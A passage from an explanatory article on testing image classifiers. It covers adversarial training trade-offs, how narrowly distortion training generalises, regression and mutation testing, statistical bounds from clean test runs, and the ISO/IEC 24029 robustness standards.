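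| Photos and noise limit | Robust networks | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 41 | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total distance of 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 10 | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | −8.5 points |

The true gap may be larger, because some robust networks had extra training data that their ordinary counterparts may have lacked. The average gaps are 7.7 to 29.5 points when the robust networks are compared with the best ordinary networks of any design, but part of that difference comes from the better designs.

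Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on unaltered images, though newer methods have reduced the loss. *Generalist++* (2025) raised an adversarially trained ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photos from 64.02% to 65.48% and slightly increased its robust accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 76% right, so most of the gap remains.

*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) compares a new kind of adversarial training with the plain kind on two networks that work out where a photo was taken by finding a matching photo. The score is the share of photos for which the first match is correct. Without adversarial training, both networks scored zero under attack. The new method raised their scores to 47.3% and 55.3%, and lost less than five points on unaltered photos. Plain adversarial training eventually reached 56.1% and 58.3%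 under attack, but lost roughly three times as much accuracy on unaltered photos.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends, as Goodfellow argued, on how often an attacker is present. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% on unaltered photos with ordinary training, and 87.3%, or 45.8% under attack, with adversarial training. If every attack on the ordinary network succeeds, and a share q of images comes from an attacker, the two versions make equally many errors when

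95.2 · (1 − q) = 87.3 · (1 − q) + 45.8 · q

which gives a q of about 15%. Below that share, the repaired network makes more mistakes overall. This treats all errors as equally serious, and a team that fears one particular error might accept the repair at a much lower share.

### Does a repair carry over to other distortions?

Correcting the search function fixes it for every list. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* that training on distorted photos has a much narrower effect. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to sort photos into 16 categories. Each network was trained on one kind of image, such as blurred, rotated or low-contrast photos, and beat people on the distortion it had trained on.

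The networks did much worse on other distortions. Training on one kind sometimes slightly improved performance on another and sometimes reduced it. The clearest case involved salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on either performed close to chance on the other.

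Training on one distortion may not provide enough variety, so Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on all the distortions except one. These networks did well on all eight kinds of image they had trained on, but they classified only 11% to 14% of images correctly when tested on the noise left out of training. Guessing would get about 6% right, and a network trained on that noise got over 70%.

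Yang and colleagues tried to repair the errors DeepHunter found by using images from gradient searches, but failed, which fits the same pattern. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) repeats the warning that networks can overfit to the particular corruptions in their training data, though it cites an earlier study for this and adds no new measurement.

The problem may be less severe for newer models, which have been trained on far more varied images. The classifier that Li and colleagues retrained on LAION-C had first been trained on two billion web images. Before retraining, it averaged 57% on the six artificial distortions, compared with 11% to 14% for the 2018 networks. Both tests used 16 categories, but the distortions were different, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

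Retraining on the six distortions raised the average to 88% and lowered accuracy on ordinary photos only from 99.8% to 99.2%. Specific training was therefore still useful after broad training. But Li and colleagues trained on all six distortions together, so their result doesn't show whether learning five of them would help with the sixth. Leaving one distortion out of training, as in the 2018 experiment, would test this on current models. Until a team has run such a test on its own model, it is safer to assume that training on fog won't improve accuracy under glare.

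### Rerunning the suite

In conventional testing, a failed test joins the regression suite and stays useful for years, but a counterexample becomes much less useful as a test once a network has trained on it, because the network may have memorised the image. Teams therefore need to keep some counterexamples out of training. For the tilted 4, they could retrain on some people's handwriting and test on tilted digits written by others. Under ISO/IEC's draft, developers should similarly keep the content of test sets independent of the training data as far as practical.

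As the zoomed digits show, the suite also has to cover cases the model handled correctly before retraining, and the team has to rerun the whole suite on every retrained copy.

Mutation testing can check whether a test suite would detect a faulty network. Ahuja and colleagues damaged a digit classifier in five ways, including adding noise to its weights and shuffling them. At the lightest setting, a mutation ratio of 0.01, all five damaged networks still scored between 96.4% and 97.0%. At a ratio of 0.1, the scores ranged from 32.0% to 94.6%.

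A team that requires 95% accuracy would release any of the five lightly damaged networks. The suite may contain images that expose the damage, but a single average hides them. Comparing the old and new networks' answers image by image would show what changed, even when a retrained network has replaced one set of errors with another and its accuracy has stayed the same.

### How much a clean run proves

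Eventually the retrained classifier passes every test, and the team has to decide whether that is enough. If the classifier fails on a share p of the images it will meet in use, its chance of passing *n* independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With 300 tests, p is 0.0099, or about 1%. A classifier with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For large *n*, this bound is approximately 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

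One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. To get back to 1%, the team would need 473 tests with no more than one failure. The team has to choose the number of tests beforehand, because adding tests until the result looks good makes the bound invalid.

The calculation also assumes that the images are independent and come from the conditions in which the classifier will work. Three hundred frames from one minute of driving show much the same road in the same light, so they provide far less evidence than 300 independent images. A random sample from a sunny city cannot establish how well the classifier will work in snow.

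Testing several versions also makes a pass weaker evidence. Suppose a team trains ten versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and tests each on a fresh random sample of 300 images. Any one version has a 4.9% chance of passing with no failures, but the chance that at least one of the ten passes is about 40%. To compensate, the team could require each version to pass on about 530 images.

None of this applies when a targeted search tries 300 perturbations of one photo and finds no errors. The search selects images that are likely to cause errors, so they don't represent the images the classifier will receive. Thirty failures among them wouldn't mean a 10% failure rate in use, and zero failures may only mean that the search was poor, as with thermometer encoding.

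A tester can estimate how often a search finds a counterexample by drawing photos at random and running the same complete search on each. If the search finds none for 300 photos, it would probably find one for fewer than 1% of photos drawn the same way. A stronger search might still find counterexamples for many of them.

### Thresholds in the ISO/IEC standards

These calculations give a team a bound, but the team can't determine from them whether 1% is acceptable. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on neural network robustness, numbered 24029. Its first part, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that gives background on existing methods.

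The second part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods such as those the verifiers use. It defines stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its input changes, and sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies. These two properties correspond closely to invariance and sensitivity tests.

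The draft that warns about changes in arithmetic is the third part, which deals with statistical methods. ISO/IEC's catalogue entry for *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* has since listed this part as a final draft awaiting formal approval. The December 2025 text requires developers to:

- specify the conditions of use and the perturbations the network should withstand;
- define thresholds by a set procedure and justify them in writing;
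- measure the effect of each perturbation separately where possible, and of meaningful combinations;
- keep testing on fresh data once the network is in use, more often where the risk is higher.

The draft's requirements for the stages of a network's life give no figure for an acceptable failure rate. A single figure would make little sense for both a photo album and a car, where other software may also catch the network's errors or make them worse. The draft requires developers who set no threshold at the start to set one during design, based on the network's baseline performance. This is practical, but it risks the same problem as DeepTest's tolerance for steering errors, which was wider for less accurate networks.

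Which failures count also depends on how the developer describes the conditions of use. The draft's example is a vision system that operates in daylight and must handle changes in lighting. Night photos would fall outside its intended domain, so failures on them wouldn't count against that domain's threshold, though the draft suggests that users may still want to know about them. Two developers could therefore follow the same procedure for similar cameras, with one promising a failure rate below 1% in daylight and the other below 5% at any hour. A buyer would have to read both justifications to compare them.
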